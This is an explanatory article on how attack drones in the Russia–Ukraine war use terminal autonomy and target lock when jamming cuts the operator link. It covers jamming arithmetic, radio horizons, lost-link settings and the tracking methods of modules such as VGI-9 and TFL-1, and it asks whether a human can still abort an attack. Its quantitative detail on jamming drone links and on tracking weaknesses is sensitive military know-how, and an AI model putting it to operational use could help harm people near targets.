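# Terminal autonomy in Ukraine-war attack drones: jamming, target lock and the loss of human takeover

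## How strike drones are flown and what human takeover means

Terminal autonomy is an attack drone's ability to fly the last stretch to its target without commands from a person. Russia and Ukraine both now use it, mainly because of jamming, which means transmitting radio noise so that a receiver cannot pick out the wanted signal. Jamming often cuts the connection between a drone and its operator shortly before the drone arrives. A drone with terminal autonomy continues to the target the operator chose. This makes a hit more likely, but nobody can correct the attack or call it off in the last seconds.

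In a typical attack, a crew launches a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. The pilot steers it by hand toward enemy lines, searching for a target on live video from its camera. When the pilot spots a truck and marks it on the screen, software aboard the drone tracks the truck in the video and steers toward it. During the descent, the pilot's video feed breaks up and goes black, but the drone keeps flying and strikes the truck or somewhere near it. The pilot may need a second drone overhead to find out whether it hit.

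Most of that sequence comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, and mostly describes the situation in 2024. According to Business Insider interviews relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN in August 2026, the drone can still continue to the object the operator selected if interference breaks the video or command channel.

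The drone in this example is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the operator steers using video from its camera. The operator link consists of two radio channels, one sending control commands up to the drone and the other sending video down. The terminal phase is the final approach, from the moment the target is in view to impact. Ukrainian sources often call it the "last mile". Target lock is a function that follows an object a person has marked and steers the drone to it. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, found that drones with such software still generally needed an operator for tasks like identifying a target. In target self-selection, the drone itself finds and chooses what to attack, without a person marking it.

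The Decoder described an early video in which a person flew a drone close to a Russian tank, jamming broke the connection, and onboard guidance took the drone the rest of the way. It added that outsiders did not know exactly what technology the drone used. Serhii Sternenko, who was raising money for more such drones, called the attack the first successful use of the technique on the battlefield. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability* wrote only that the video "purports to show" an attack without the operator in its last moments. A fundraiser's clip is weak evidence, but the technique did spread. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters that by November 2025 Ukraine had rolled out dozens of these systems, some of them in thousands of drones. A pilot with the call sign Mex told them he could not have made one 20-kilometre strike without the guidance. They described the target as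 "what appeared to be a Russian tank".

### Which drones have an operator to lose

Ukrainian units classify their strike drones by range. According to Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, FPV drones can reach around 35 km behind the front line. "Middle strike" covers distances from there to about 300 km, and anything further is "deep strike".

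The short-range class consists mostly of quadcopters, and Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, by CSIS's count. A person flies each drone until it locks onto a target, or until impact if it has no target lock. Target lock therefore replaces the pilot only at the end of the flight. A drone that loses its connection before the pilot has brought it within reach of a target may fail, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.

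Many short-range drones no longer use radio. They trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries both commands and video, so radio jamming cannot cut the link. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. If the cable breaks, the drone is useless, but otherwise the operator stays connected until impact. An attacker who loses control in the last seconds has therefore usually chosen a radio drone over a cabled one, often for sensible reasons such as payload.

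Mid-range drones are mostly fixed-wing aircraft. Farrell watched a crew catapult the Zozulia, a propeller drone the size of a small car, into the night sky. Operators who could be anywhere in Ukraine would then fly it over satellite internet. Two smaller types in the same regiment, the Ram-2X and the Bulava, each work with a reconnaissance drone that relays the radio signal. The American-built Hornet, which costs around $5,000, carries a Starlink satellite terminal. All of these drones have an operator in the final approach, but the operator can lose the connection without any action by the enemy. Many attacks end in a steep dive, and Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in the interview relayed by UNIAN that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes make the Hornet's antenna lose the satellite.

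Long-range drones are the hardest to classify. The basic version follows a route loaded before launch, often with more than a thousand waypoints according to CSIS, and compares what its camera records with stored satellite and terrain images. Russia has added image-based navigation to the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, relays a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that stored imagery makes these drones less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. A drone of this kind has no operator during the final approach, so there is no human control for jamming to cut off.

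Operators can steer some long-range drones in flight, though. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) describes Shaheds with cameras and with modems that relay data between drones, so that Russian operators can pick targets from live video, avoid decoys and change course in the terminal phase. In April 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said there were recorded cases of an operator deliberately steering a Shahed at cars or at mobile fire groups, the truck-mounted teams that hunt drones (RBC-Ukraine, *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops*, 2026). CSIS describes the final approach of the Ukrainian Lyutyi, which attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, as mainly manual, but the evidence for this is thin. Officials declined to explain how operators keep contact at that distance, and the study adds that missions often proceed without an optical channel,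 which is hard to reconcile with manual steering.

Range is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is in control at the end of the flight. Nearly all short-range and mid-range strike drones, and a growing but unknown share of long-range ones, have an operator who could lose control during the final approach.

### Takeover and its four conditions

Human takeover, or handback, means that the operator takes control back from the automation to correct or abort the attack. The last point of human control is the latest moment at which a person can still redirect or stop the weapon. For a drone controlled through a cable, that moment comes just before impact. For a long-range drone on a fixed route with no live link, it comes at launch, hours before impact. For an FPV drone with target lock and a radio link, it comes when the link fails, which nobody can predict. The pilot therefore locks onto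 a target without knowing whether there will be a later chance to change course.

A 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the general worry about autonomy in weapons as growing distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. With target lock, the distance in time is only seconds, but the distance in understanding can still be large, because someone can step out of a doorway next to a targeted truck while the drone is descending.

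What would the pilot need in order to stop it? ICRC (2019), in a paper for intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons, listed situational awareness, enough time, and a mechanism for taking back control or deactivating the system, either a communication link or physical controls. For a drone it helps to split the mechanism in two, since a command can reach the aircraft and have no effect. That gives four conditions:

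- A picture. The video has to arrive, and it has to be clear and recent enough to show that something is wrong. CSIS notes that analogue video of poor resolution remains common because it is cheap, and mentions signal delays of two to three seconds among the things operators contend with.
- A command channel. It can fail separately from the video. An operator who has only the video can watch the mistake happen.
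- Time. The operator has to notice, decide and act, and the drone then has to turn away before it arrives.
- A drone that obeys. The designer decides what the controls still do after lock. CSIS describes one widely used system that leaves the pilot slight adjustments to the path while the link holds. Ukraine's defence ministry, as UNIAN relays it, says of another drone that in the terminal phase the operator controls only the speed.

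Takeover needs all four conditions at once, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. A better radio doesn't help if the drone ignores steering after lock, and even a well-designed abort function needs a working radio link. An operator who has lost video but still has a command channel could send an abort blind, but the lost picture would be the only reason to send it. A crew that aborted whenever video failed would lose the benefit of target lock, which it installed so that the drone could continue its attack without the picture.

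Asaro, a philosopher who has long argued for limits on such weapons, sets a stricter standard than the four conditions. In his statement on the control of weapons, he says the operator must have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, and take an active mental part in every attack. The four conditions cover only whether a person could step in, not whether that person is paying attention or cares.

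Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*, investigated footage of an FPV drone striking a young civilian in eastern Ukraine, which Russian military channels had celebrated as the elimination of enemy forces. The pilot had fifteen seconds to look at the target and struck anyway. No engineering requirement would have prevented that, but engineering can give operators the ability to stop an attack if they are willing to use it.

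When one of the conditions fails, the outcome depends on the drone's lost-link behaviour, which is whether its makers or crew have set it to land, return, fall or continue when the operator link drops. Drones with target lock continue. The Latvian company Origin Robotics made the opposite choice for its Blaze interceptor, which uses computer vision to home in on other aircraft but destroys itself if the link breaks, according to UNIAN. Safety engineers would call this fail-safe behaviour, because it is meant to leave the system in the least harmful state after a fault. Drone makers use the term more loosely, and CSIS applies it to a mode that keeps a jammed FPV drone on course so that it does not crash and can continue the mission. That protects the mission but may not be the least harmful outcome for people below, so a buyer who writes "fail-safe" into a contract should probably say which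 meaning applies.

### What a requirement can ask for

A military requirement is a written statement of what a weapon must do and under what conditions, which the buyer settles before purchase. A performance threshold is the minimum result that the buyer will accept. "The operator can abort the attack" is a requirement. To turn it into something testable, the buyer has to add a threshold and the test conditions: say, a successful abort in 95 of 100 approaches, up to three seconds before impact, against a jammer of stated power. (Those figures only illustrate the form.)

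A drone can meet its design requirements and still perform poorly in conditions they didn't anticipate. CSIS gives the example of the X2, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio. Its design followed US procurement requirements from the early 2010s, which were written with places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where there was little or no jamming, so the drone used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine, Russian jamming broke its communications and cut its range, as the company's engineers had warned, and its reputation among Ukrainian troops suffered.

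The assumption that the operator can intervene is very common, and it can fail in the same way. ICRC (2022) includes "timely intervention and deactivation" among the limits it wants states to place on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, names human–machine interaction during use as one of three main forms of control that have emerged from the international debate, alongside control over the weapon's parameters and the environment where it operates. Human intervention is appealing because no designer can list everything that might go wrong in a descent, and a person who can stop the attack covers the cases the designer missed.

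The assumption also fits earlier autonomous weapons better than it fits FPV drones. The autonomous weapons that ICRC (2026) describes as already in use target military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. A supervisor on a warship who watches its defensive guns can reach a physical switch, but a pilot 20 km from the drone can intervene only through the operator link.

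The CSIS study shows how easily the two situations can be confused. It lists among its main findings that operators can currently override autonomous functions. Its section on navigation explains that the drone locks on from beyond jamming range and "proceeds without a human in the loop". These statements can both be true, since an operator may be able to override the drone until the final approach but not during it. A requirement that mentions only the override leaves unclear whether it must still work during the final approach.

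The final approach is also when an override would be most useful. From a kilometre away, a vehicle is a blur on the pilot's analogue screen. As the drone closes, the pilot could see that the truck is a civilian van, that people are standing beside it, or that the drone has locked onto something else (a wrong lock). But Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, with a radius that CSIS puts at roughly 200 to 300 metres. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about eleven seconds. The pilot would have the best view of the target in those seconds, but is also most likely to lose the video then. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that systems with little or no data link can also leave few operator logs or video feeds from which to establish whether an attack was lawful.

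A requirement for human intervention may be hard to meet if the link is least reliable when intervention matters most. Of the three forms of control that UNIDIR names, only interaction during use depends on the link. A buyer can still restrict in advance what the drone may lock onto, and a commander can restrict where crews use it, but neither restriction helps a person who steps out of a doorway after the video feed is lost.

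## Why the radio link fails close to the target

A drone's radio link fails when the operator's signal becomes too weak, or other transmissions too strong, for the receiver to pick out the commands. A drone closing on a defended target often faces both problems at once. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) calls the radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using these drones. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. By his count, enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of the team's sorties. Some of those losses were avoidable, since commanders occasionally insisted on flights when jammers were almost certainly running near the target.

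### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers measure the problem with the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the jamming power arriving at a receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal arriving there. In free space, with no ground or obstacles in the way, received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the power. For a drone's command receiver this gives:

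jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Both distances are measured to the drone, and "power" includes the effect of a directional antenna. *Objective 3.10*, a lesson on electromagnetic warfare from an engineering course, derives the same formula inverted, as a signal-to-jamming ratio.

Engineers usually state the ratio of jamming to signal strength in decibels (dB) because it covers such a wide range. A ratio of ten is 10 dB, and a ratio of a hundred is 20 dB. At 0 dB the jamming and the signal are equally strong, and Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, explains that jamming below that level is usually ineffective. The level at which a link fails depends on the receiver. In one worked example in *Objective 3.10*, a radio still works when the jamming is nearly 17 times as strong as the signal.

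Suppose that a jammer sits on the target and the operator is 12 km away, with the drone flying straight from one to the other. The formula gives these values, with everything measured against the situation 2 km from the target:

| Drone's distance from jammer | Jamming received | Operator's signal received | Jamming-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 km | 4 times | 0.83 | 5 times |
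| 500 m | 16 times | 0.76 | 21 times |
| 300 m | 44 times | 0.73 | 61 times |
| 100 m | 400 times | 0.71 | 566 times |

As the drone closes from 2 km to 300 m from the jammer, the jamming it receives grows 44-fold, or about 16 dB, while the operator's signal loses only about a quarter of its strength. The operator can do little about this from 12 km away, because matching the increase would take a transmitter 44 times as powerful.

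The same arithmetic explains why small jammers work. When the drone is 250 m from a jammer at the target, the jammer needs to put only about one 2,200th of the operator's power into the drone's channel to equal the operator's signal. A jammer small enough for a soldier to carry can therefore spread its power over many channels and still drown out a much stronger transmitter far away.

Near the ground, the free-space rule overestimates the operator's signal, because a signal that reflects off the ground partly cancels the one that travels directly. In Warrington's formula for low antennas, received power is proportional to the square of the drone's height and inversely proportional to the fourth power of distance. By that formula, a drone about 10 km from its operator would keep only about a sixteenth of the command signal when it descends from 40 m to 10 m. The signal from a jammer a few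 hundred metres away weakens far less, because the free-space rule still roughly holds at short range. The descent can therefore raise the jamming-to-signal ratio by about 12 dB, in addition to the effect of distance. Warrington cautions that the formula is an estimate that ignores terrain and vegetation.

### Whether commands or video fail first

The drone receives commands and the operator receives video, so a jammer on the target affects the two channels differently. The command receiver gets closer to the jammer as the drone approaches. The video receiver stays with the operator, about 12 km from both the jammer and the drone's video transmitter at the end of the flight. Distance then gives the jammer no advantage over the video signal, so blocking the video takes more power, a better position or a more focused antenna. Judging by geometry alone, a small jammer on the target should cut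 the commands first, leaving the operator with video from a drone that no longer responds.

Some footage fits this. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) shows a frame from a jammed Russian drone whose picture is still arriving, with the warning RXLOSS, which means the drone has lost contact with the remote control. The intercepted Ukrainian video described by Euromaidan Press shows the same warning several times in its first minute, while the drone keeps transmitting. Russian forces recorded that video with their own receiver, though, so it proves that the drone was sending pictures but not what the pilot could see. The control link also evidently came back, because the drone displayed a request to confirm the target and then locked on.

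Accounts from 2026 mostly describe video, instead of the command link, as the weak point. In January, Schwennesen visited a workshop run by a Ukrainian strike unit, whose command links had held up well against Russian jamming. In *Eyewitness to war*, he describes video as the "persistent bottleneck". Russian jammers scan for it from elevated positions well behind the front, and the analogue video that most FPV drones use is easy to detect and overpower. An engineer told him that the Russians are trying to blind the pilot by filling the screen with static. According to 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio expert known as "Flash", also said that Russian front-line jamming now concentrates on video so that the operator loses sight just before the strike. He considered this the correct approach.

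Schwennesen's evidence comes from only one well-equipped unit, and Beskrestnov's remarks reached 112.ua from Telegram through another news outlet. But the two sources agree, and the explanation is plausible. Command links carry little data, so engineers can protect them by changing frequency and adding spare receivers. Video needs far more bandwidth, so it is harder to protect. Digital video resists jamming better, but Schwennesen notes that it costs more and adds delay, which matters when a pilot is steering by it.

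A drone with an ordinary receiver most likely loses commands before video when it nears a small jammer on the target. Video most likely fails first against the larger systems that Russia now directs at the video link. Either failure prevents the operator from making an informed takeover.

### Jamming bubbles and long-range jamming

CSIS also describes long-range jamming, in which Russian units use large generators and specialised equipment to disrupt signals over much wider areas than the protective bubbles of 200 to 300 m around valuable equipment.

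The difference comes largely from the antennas. Ukrainska Pravda explains that a portable jammer typically has a dome antenna, which transmits in every direction. This protects against drones from any side but spreads the energy thinly, which limits the radius to the same 200 to 300 m. A directional antenna concentrates its energy in a narrow angle and can jam a drone several kilometres away, but its crew has to know where the drone is.

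The radius within which jamming overwhelms the signal depends on the operator's distance from the jammer. In the free-space formula, the two grow in proportion, so the same jammer protects a circle twice as wide against an operator twice as far away. Warrington's ground-level formula gives the same result. A test with the operator 2 km from the jammer would therefore make a drone seem much more resistant to jamming than it will be with the operator 12 km away.

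Frequency matters as much as distance, because a jammer only affects the channels it transmits on. In one sector that Beskrestnov described to Ukrainska Pravda, 20 per cent of Russian drones used frequencies between 400 and 490 MHz, 30 per cent used 720 to 1,020 MHz, and the rest used 2.1 to 2.3 GHz. A jammer that covers all these bands has less power for each. In free space, spreading the same power over four times as much spectrum halves the jamming radius.

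Frequency hopping takes advantage of this. The transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a sequence that both know, so a jammer has to follow them or cover the whole range. Bluetooth headphones also hop, 1,600 times a second across 79 channels. Hopping was still rare on FPV drones when Jajcay served. By April 2026 Russian operators were using it increasingly, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s prominent drone expert “Flash”* (2026), and Beskrestnov said simple broad-spectrum jamming no longer worked. He also wanted Ukrainian manufacturers to supply more video jammers, so both armies now seem to be trying to jam the pilot's video feed.

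Long-range jamming can cut the link before the pilot has found anything to attack, so the drone has no marked target to follow. A bubble cuts the link after the pilot has had time to choose a target. Target lock is mainly a response to bubbles. It lets the drone keep following the marked target, but the operator still loses control inside the bubble.

### Jamming by the drone's own side

Ukrainian jammers bring down Ukrainian drones as well. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with them. Jajcay's team usually received a warning before its own side started jamming, and then could not take off, sometimes for hours. About three per cent of its sorties failed because no warning came. Infantry and vehicle crews with portable jammers added to the problem, because they often switched them on as soon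 as they heard a drone, before they knew whose it was.

Drones also interfere with each other. On a busy part of the front, as many as a dozen teams could be competing for a handful of frequencies, and a team might wait half an hour for a free one. If two drones ended up on the same channel, the usual result was a crash. By Jajcay's count, interference from other drones caused at least another three per cent of his team's missions to fail.

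His figures cover one team in one hard-fought sector, so they can't be generalized to the whole front. But they show that a pilot cannot easily predict when the link will fail. Russian jammers ground Russian drones too, so the Russians have a reason to switch the jammers on and off. Some jammers also don't work as their users expect. Ukrainska Pravda's sources describe soldiers who had hidden jammer antennas inside metal boxes or under nets that block the signal. A pilot may therefore have a perfect picture all the way to one truck and lose it 300 m from the next.

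### The radio horizon

Many links would fail near the ground without any jamming. At the frequencies these drones use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and buildings between the operator and the drone can block them. Even smooth ground does this eventually, because the earth curves. The greatest distance at which two antennas still have a clear path is the radio horizon:

distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

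Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. (*Objective 3.10* gives the formula without units; this version assumes feet and miles and converts them.)

Over perfectly smooth ground, an operator's antenna on a 4 m mast has a radio horizon of about 8 km. If the target is 20 km away, the drone must stay about 8 m above the ground for its own horizon to cover the other 12 km. Below that height, the Earth's curvature blocks the direct path. For a target 30 km away, the minimum height rises to about 28 m. At 10 km, curvature hardly matters, since the drone could descend to within 20 cm of the ground before losing the direct path.

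Yet Jajcay reports that drones, often flown from up to 10 km away, started to lose their connection near the ground. He blames obstacles. The Earth's curvature can't explain the loss at that distance. A signal from a low antenna 10 km away arrives almost horizontally, so anything that stands near the target casts a radio shadow nearly as tall as itself. Behind a 15 m row of trees, the drone enters the shadow at about 15 m. The signal weakens quickly there, although some of it passes through the foliage or bends over the top. In a steep dive, this may affect only the last second or so. A drone that approaches low along a road can lose the link much earlier, and a target behind a tall building or a hill may be impossible to attack at all.

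As a crude workaround, Jajcay's colleagues flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it there after the signal disappeared. This worked badly against small targets such as doorways. So even before anyone fitted drones with target lock, pilots were giving up control in the last moments of flight, although an unguided drone could travel only a short distance this way.

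Obstacles also make combat footage harder to interpret. The War Zone reports that video from FPV drones often becomes patchy or cuts out just before impact, either because of jammers on the target or because the drone loses line of sight. A clip that ends in static doesn't show which one caused it, so counting every such clip as jamming would overstate jamming's effect.

A second drone hovering high up to relay the signal can help with both problems, because it has a clear view over the trees and is closer to the attacking drone than the operator is. In free space, a relay 2 km from the target would deliver 36 times as much power as the same transmitter 12 km away, which almost cancels the 44-fold rise in jamming calculated above. But the relay needs its own link to the operator, and CSIS notes that relays aren't always available or reliable in battle.

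### Losing the satellite in a dive

A satellite link avoids the radio horizon because the signal comes from above. The Hornet's Starlink connection still drops in some steep dives, probably because the dive tilts the antenna away from the satellites.

The Hornet's cameras can pick up a target from an average of 300 to 500 m, and the drone can then dive on its own from a height of 200 to 300 m, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. If the connection drops when the dive begins, the operator loses control several hundred metres from the target, roughly where an FPV drone would come within range of a jammer. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator, attributed signal loss before impact partly to Russian jamming and partly to the design of many of the drones, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian report of his interview.

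Russia also jams Starlink directly. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes a system of six trailers, each with a dish that disrupts Starlink channels. Beskrestnov put the cost of a version with eight dishes at $1.5 million. Euromaidan Press doubts that these systems are a dependable defence, and they make large, expensive targets for the drones they are supposed to stop. A drone's dive also interrupts the link, at no cost to the defender. This happens as readily on a training range as in combat, so a buyer could measure how often it occurs before any drone reaches the front.

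### What a drone does when the link drops

Every remotely controlled aircraft behaves in some way when it loses its radio link, even if nobody chose that behaviour. According to Ukrainska Pravda, a successfully jammed drone usually crashes, or returns to base if it can.

FPV drones were developed from hobby drones, which were built for racing and aerobatics and fly close to their pilots and often close to other people. If a hobby drone stops responding, it makes sense to cut the motors, because this brings it down at once and prevents it from flying off at high speed. A strike drone that does the same falls short of its target, and its crew loses the drone and the charge. In Jajcay's team, unannounced friendly jamming made drones "fall out of the sky".

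Landing is gentler and suits an expensive aircraft over open ground, but near enemy lines it gives the enemy an intact drone and its explosives.

Returning home is sensible for a civilian camera drone, but it requires the drone to know where it is and where it started. The FPV drones that Jajcay flew were built without a compass, satellite navigation or inertial navigation (which tracks position by sensing the aircraft's own movements) to keep the price down. Satellite navigation would often have been useless because both armies jam it. Even a drone that could find its way back would carry a live charge toward its own crew.

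A drone that loses its link can continue the attack only if it keeps flying. At its simplest, an autopilot holds the drone on its last course, which The War Zone considers somewhat effective against stationary targets. Some drones can also hold their height and speed to cross a jammed area and regain the link on the other side. The drone in the intercepted footage, which shows repeated RXLOSS warnings, would never have reached the point of locking on if it had cut its motors at the first warning.

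Under the civilian defaults, a drone that loses its link falls, lands or turns back, which ends the attack whether or not the operator wants that. Jamming therefore gives some protection to people near the target, including those the pilot had not noticed, although a falling drone with a charge is still dangerous to anyone below it. This protection is lost if the drone can complete the strike without a link, and the crew still needs a working link to stop it.

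## What a target-lock system does between lock and impact

A target-lock system takes over from the pilot in the last few hundred metres, tracking the target and steering the drone toward it. Several Ukrainian companies sell such systems as small modules that fit existing drones. Manufacturers told CSIS that one module, VGI-9, is among the most widely used, and its study describes an attack with VGI-9 from launch to impact.

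### An attack with VGI-9

Before each mission, the crew enters a PIN to activate the targeting function, so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its guidance. The PIN doesn't limit what the lock can follow.

The pilot then flies the drone by hand toward the attack area. The screen shows live video, with an enlarged section in one corner to help identify targets. It also shows the received signal strength and the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the signal with noise and interference. According to CSIS, this ratio drops close to zero or below under enemy jamming. It is presumably in decibels, since a plain ratio of two powers can't be negative. These readings measure the link at the drone's current position, so the pilot can't use them to detect a jammer that is still switched off.

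If the link deteriorates before the pilot has found a target, the pilot can hold the drone at a steady height and switch on a cruise control mode, which keeps height, speed and direction constant. The drone then crosses the jammed area, and the pilot can resume control on the other side. Nobody can change the drone's course until the link returns. At 80 km/h, crossing a jamming bubble with a radius of 300 m takes up to 27 seconds. CSIS doesn't say what the drone does if the link never comes back, although it is carrying a live charge and has no target.

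Once the drone reaches the target area, the pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The system then "locks on to the selected point" and begins its descent without further input, so a single action both selects the target and starts the attack. CSIS describes no pause for the pilot to check that the software has the right object before committing to the strike. Other designs seem to separate selecting the target from starting the attack. In footage that Russian forces intercepted, the drone prompted for confirmation of the target before it locked on.

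While the link holds, the pilot can make small corrections with the right-hand stick, for example to steer toward the thinnest armour on a tank. The study mentions no command that cancels the descent, though one may exist. If the link fails, the software flies the rest of the way. CSIS says the system can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h but is much better at reaching a tank than at hitting a chosen part of it.

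| Stage | Who steers | What the operator can change while the link holds | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight out and search | Pilot | Course, speed, height and choice of target | No target lock to continue the attack; the drone follows its lost-link setting |
| Crossing a jammed area | Software holds height, speed and direction | Presumably can switch the mode off | The drone flies straight on |
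| Descent after lock | Software | Small corrections to the path | The software completes the attack |

### Following and steering

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which makes a rival module, showed CSIS how the work divides after lock. The pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took control. One algorithm tracked the truck's movement while another flew the drone.

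The software follows the target by looking for the best match to it in each new video frame and passing that position to the part of the system that steers. The target shifts in the picture because both it and the drone are moving, and it grows as the drone gets closer.

To hit a moving target efficiently, the drone has to aim ahead of it. In the 11 seconds or so that a drone takes to cover the last 300 m, a truck at 40 km/h travels about 120 m. If the drone always pointed at the truck's current position, it would end up chasing the truck from behind. A drone on a collision path instead keeps the target's bearing constant as it approaches. Sailors use the same geometry to avoid collisions, since a ship that gets closer while its bearing stays constant is going to hit them. CSIS doesn't say exactly how VGI-9 steers toward a moving target.

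The steering algorithm needs only the target's position and movement. If the tracking algorithm gives it the wrong vehicle's position, it steers toward that vehicle just as accurately. A smooth descent is therefore no evidence that the drone is heading for the right object.

Software has an advantage over the pilot because it takes its picture directly from the drone's camera, so it isn't affected by static on the radio link or by the delay of sending video out and commands back. But neither the software nor the pilot can use detail that the camera hasn't captured. If the camera's picture is 100 degrees wide and 720 pixels across, a truck 7 m long spans about six pixels at 500 m, and a person standing next to it is less than half a pixel wide. At 50 m, the truck spans nearly 60 pixels and the person about four. A better camera or a narrower lens would capture more detail at both distances,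 but objects would still appear about ten times wider at 50 m than at 500 m. A pilot who locks on at 500 m may be unable to see a bystander who would be visible a few seconds later.

### Three ways of following a target

The simplest method stores the patch of the picture around the pilot's mark and looks for the most similar patch in the next frame. CSIS calls this "pixel lock". The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares selecting a target to using the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. The method can follow almost anything with a distinct appearance, such as a vehicle, a bunker or a doorway, because it doesn't need to identify what it follows. It stores only a pattern of brightness or colour and doesn't separate a truck from the road, so the patch may contain some of both. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the newspaper that shadows and treelines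 can defeat this kind of lock, because the pixels change even though the vehicle is the same. He sells an alternative, but this weakness follows from the method itself.

A system can instead separate the object from its background and follow the outline. In The Fourth Law's demonstration, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) continually refined the truck's boundaries. This gives the software the object's size and shape, so it can distinguish the truck from the road even as the truck turns. The outline does not identify the object, however, so the same procedure could follow a tractor or an ambulance.

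Class recognition adds that information, at least roughly. Developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures to sort what the camera shows into categories such as "tank" or "truck". When a truck drives through a shadow, the software can look for a truck instead of a particular set of pixels. Azhnyuk presents class recognition as one of the biggest improvements in his product. The software still has to work out whether a truck it recognises is the one the pilot marked.

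The software's target categories are also coarse. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that such software can tell a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". She attributed part of the problem to the data Ukrainian drones have collected, most of which comes from cheap analogue cameras. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, reports that an engineer whose brigade had bought The Fourth Law's modules considered reliable AI targeting "extremely difficult", especially recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

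These methods can be combined, and a product's marketing rarely makes clear which one is working at a given moment. None of them captures the pilot's reason for choosing the target. A pilot might attack a truck because soldiers were unloading ammunition from it a minute earlier, but the system has only a patch of pixels, an outline or the label "truck". If the soldiers leave and a civilian climbs in, the truck looks the same and the lock continues. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight accordingly, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

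In 2025, two Ukrainian soldiers sent a Bumblebee drone against a warehouse in Borysivka that Russian troops were using, according to a New York Times account excerpted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The drone lost its connection during the descent, but its software stayed locked on the building and adjusted course and speed. It hit an outside wall and exploded. Drones under human control had missed the building. Nobody could tell whether any Russian soldiers were hurt, but one of the operators was satisfied because he expected them to move. The crew wanted to make the people inside leave, but the software tracked only the building, so the drone would have flown the same way if those people had already gone or if villagers had taken shelter there.

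### TFL-1 and ZIR

Velhan reports that The Fourth Law's module, TFL-1, guides the drone through the final 400 to 500 m and has three modes. Green is manual tracking, red is AI targeting, and blue uses an enhanced neural network for armoured targets. The published descriptions add little to these labels. Green probably means the pilot is flying, and the red square in the CSIS demonstration matches the red mode, but it is unclear whether blue tracks only armoured targets or just tracks them better. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists the same modes and distances, along with a "target-refinement function" and the claim that new operators can learn the system in about ten seconds. It relays another outlet's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

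The distance at which the software takes over seems to be growing. In July 2025, The Fourth Law said its module controls the last 500 m, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). A later profile by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter about the country's weapons industry, gives 500 to 1,000 m for the company's own drone, the Lupynis-10. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported that the operator of the Kolibri, a newer drone with The Fourth Law's guidance, can designate a target from up to 1,000 m away, even if it is moving at 80 km/h. All these figures appear to come from manufacturers. Locking on from 1,000 m lets the pilot select the target well outside the usual jamming range, while the video feed still works, but the target appears only half as large as it would from 500 m.

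TFL-1 also has a cruise mode. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a drone that loses control because of jamming can switch to this mode and continue along its trajectory until control returns. CSIS describes an equivalent mode on VGI-9 that the pilot has to activate, which might be impossible if the command link is lost suddenly. An automatic switch would solve that problem, but the drone would then keep flying without anyone having decided that it should, unless the crew made that choice before launch.

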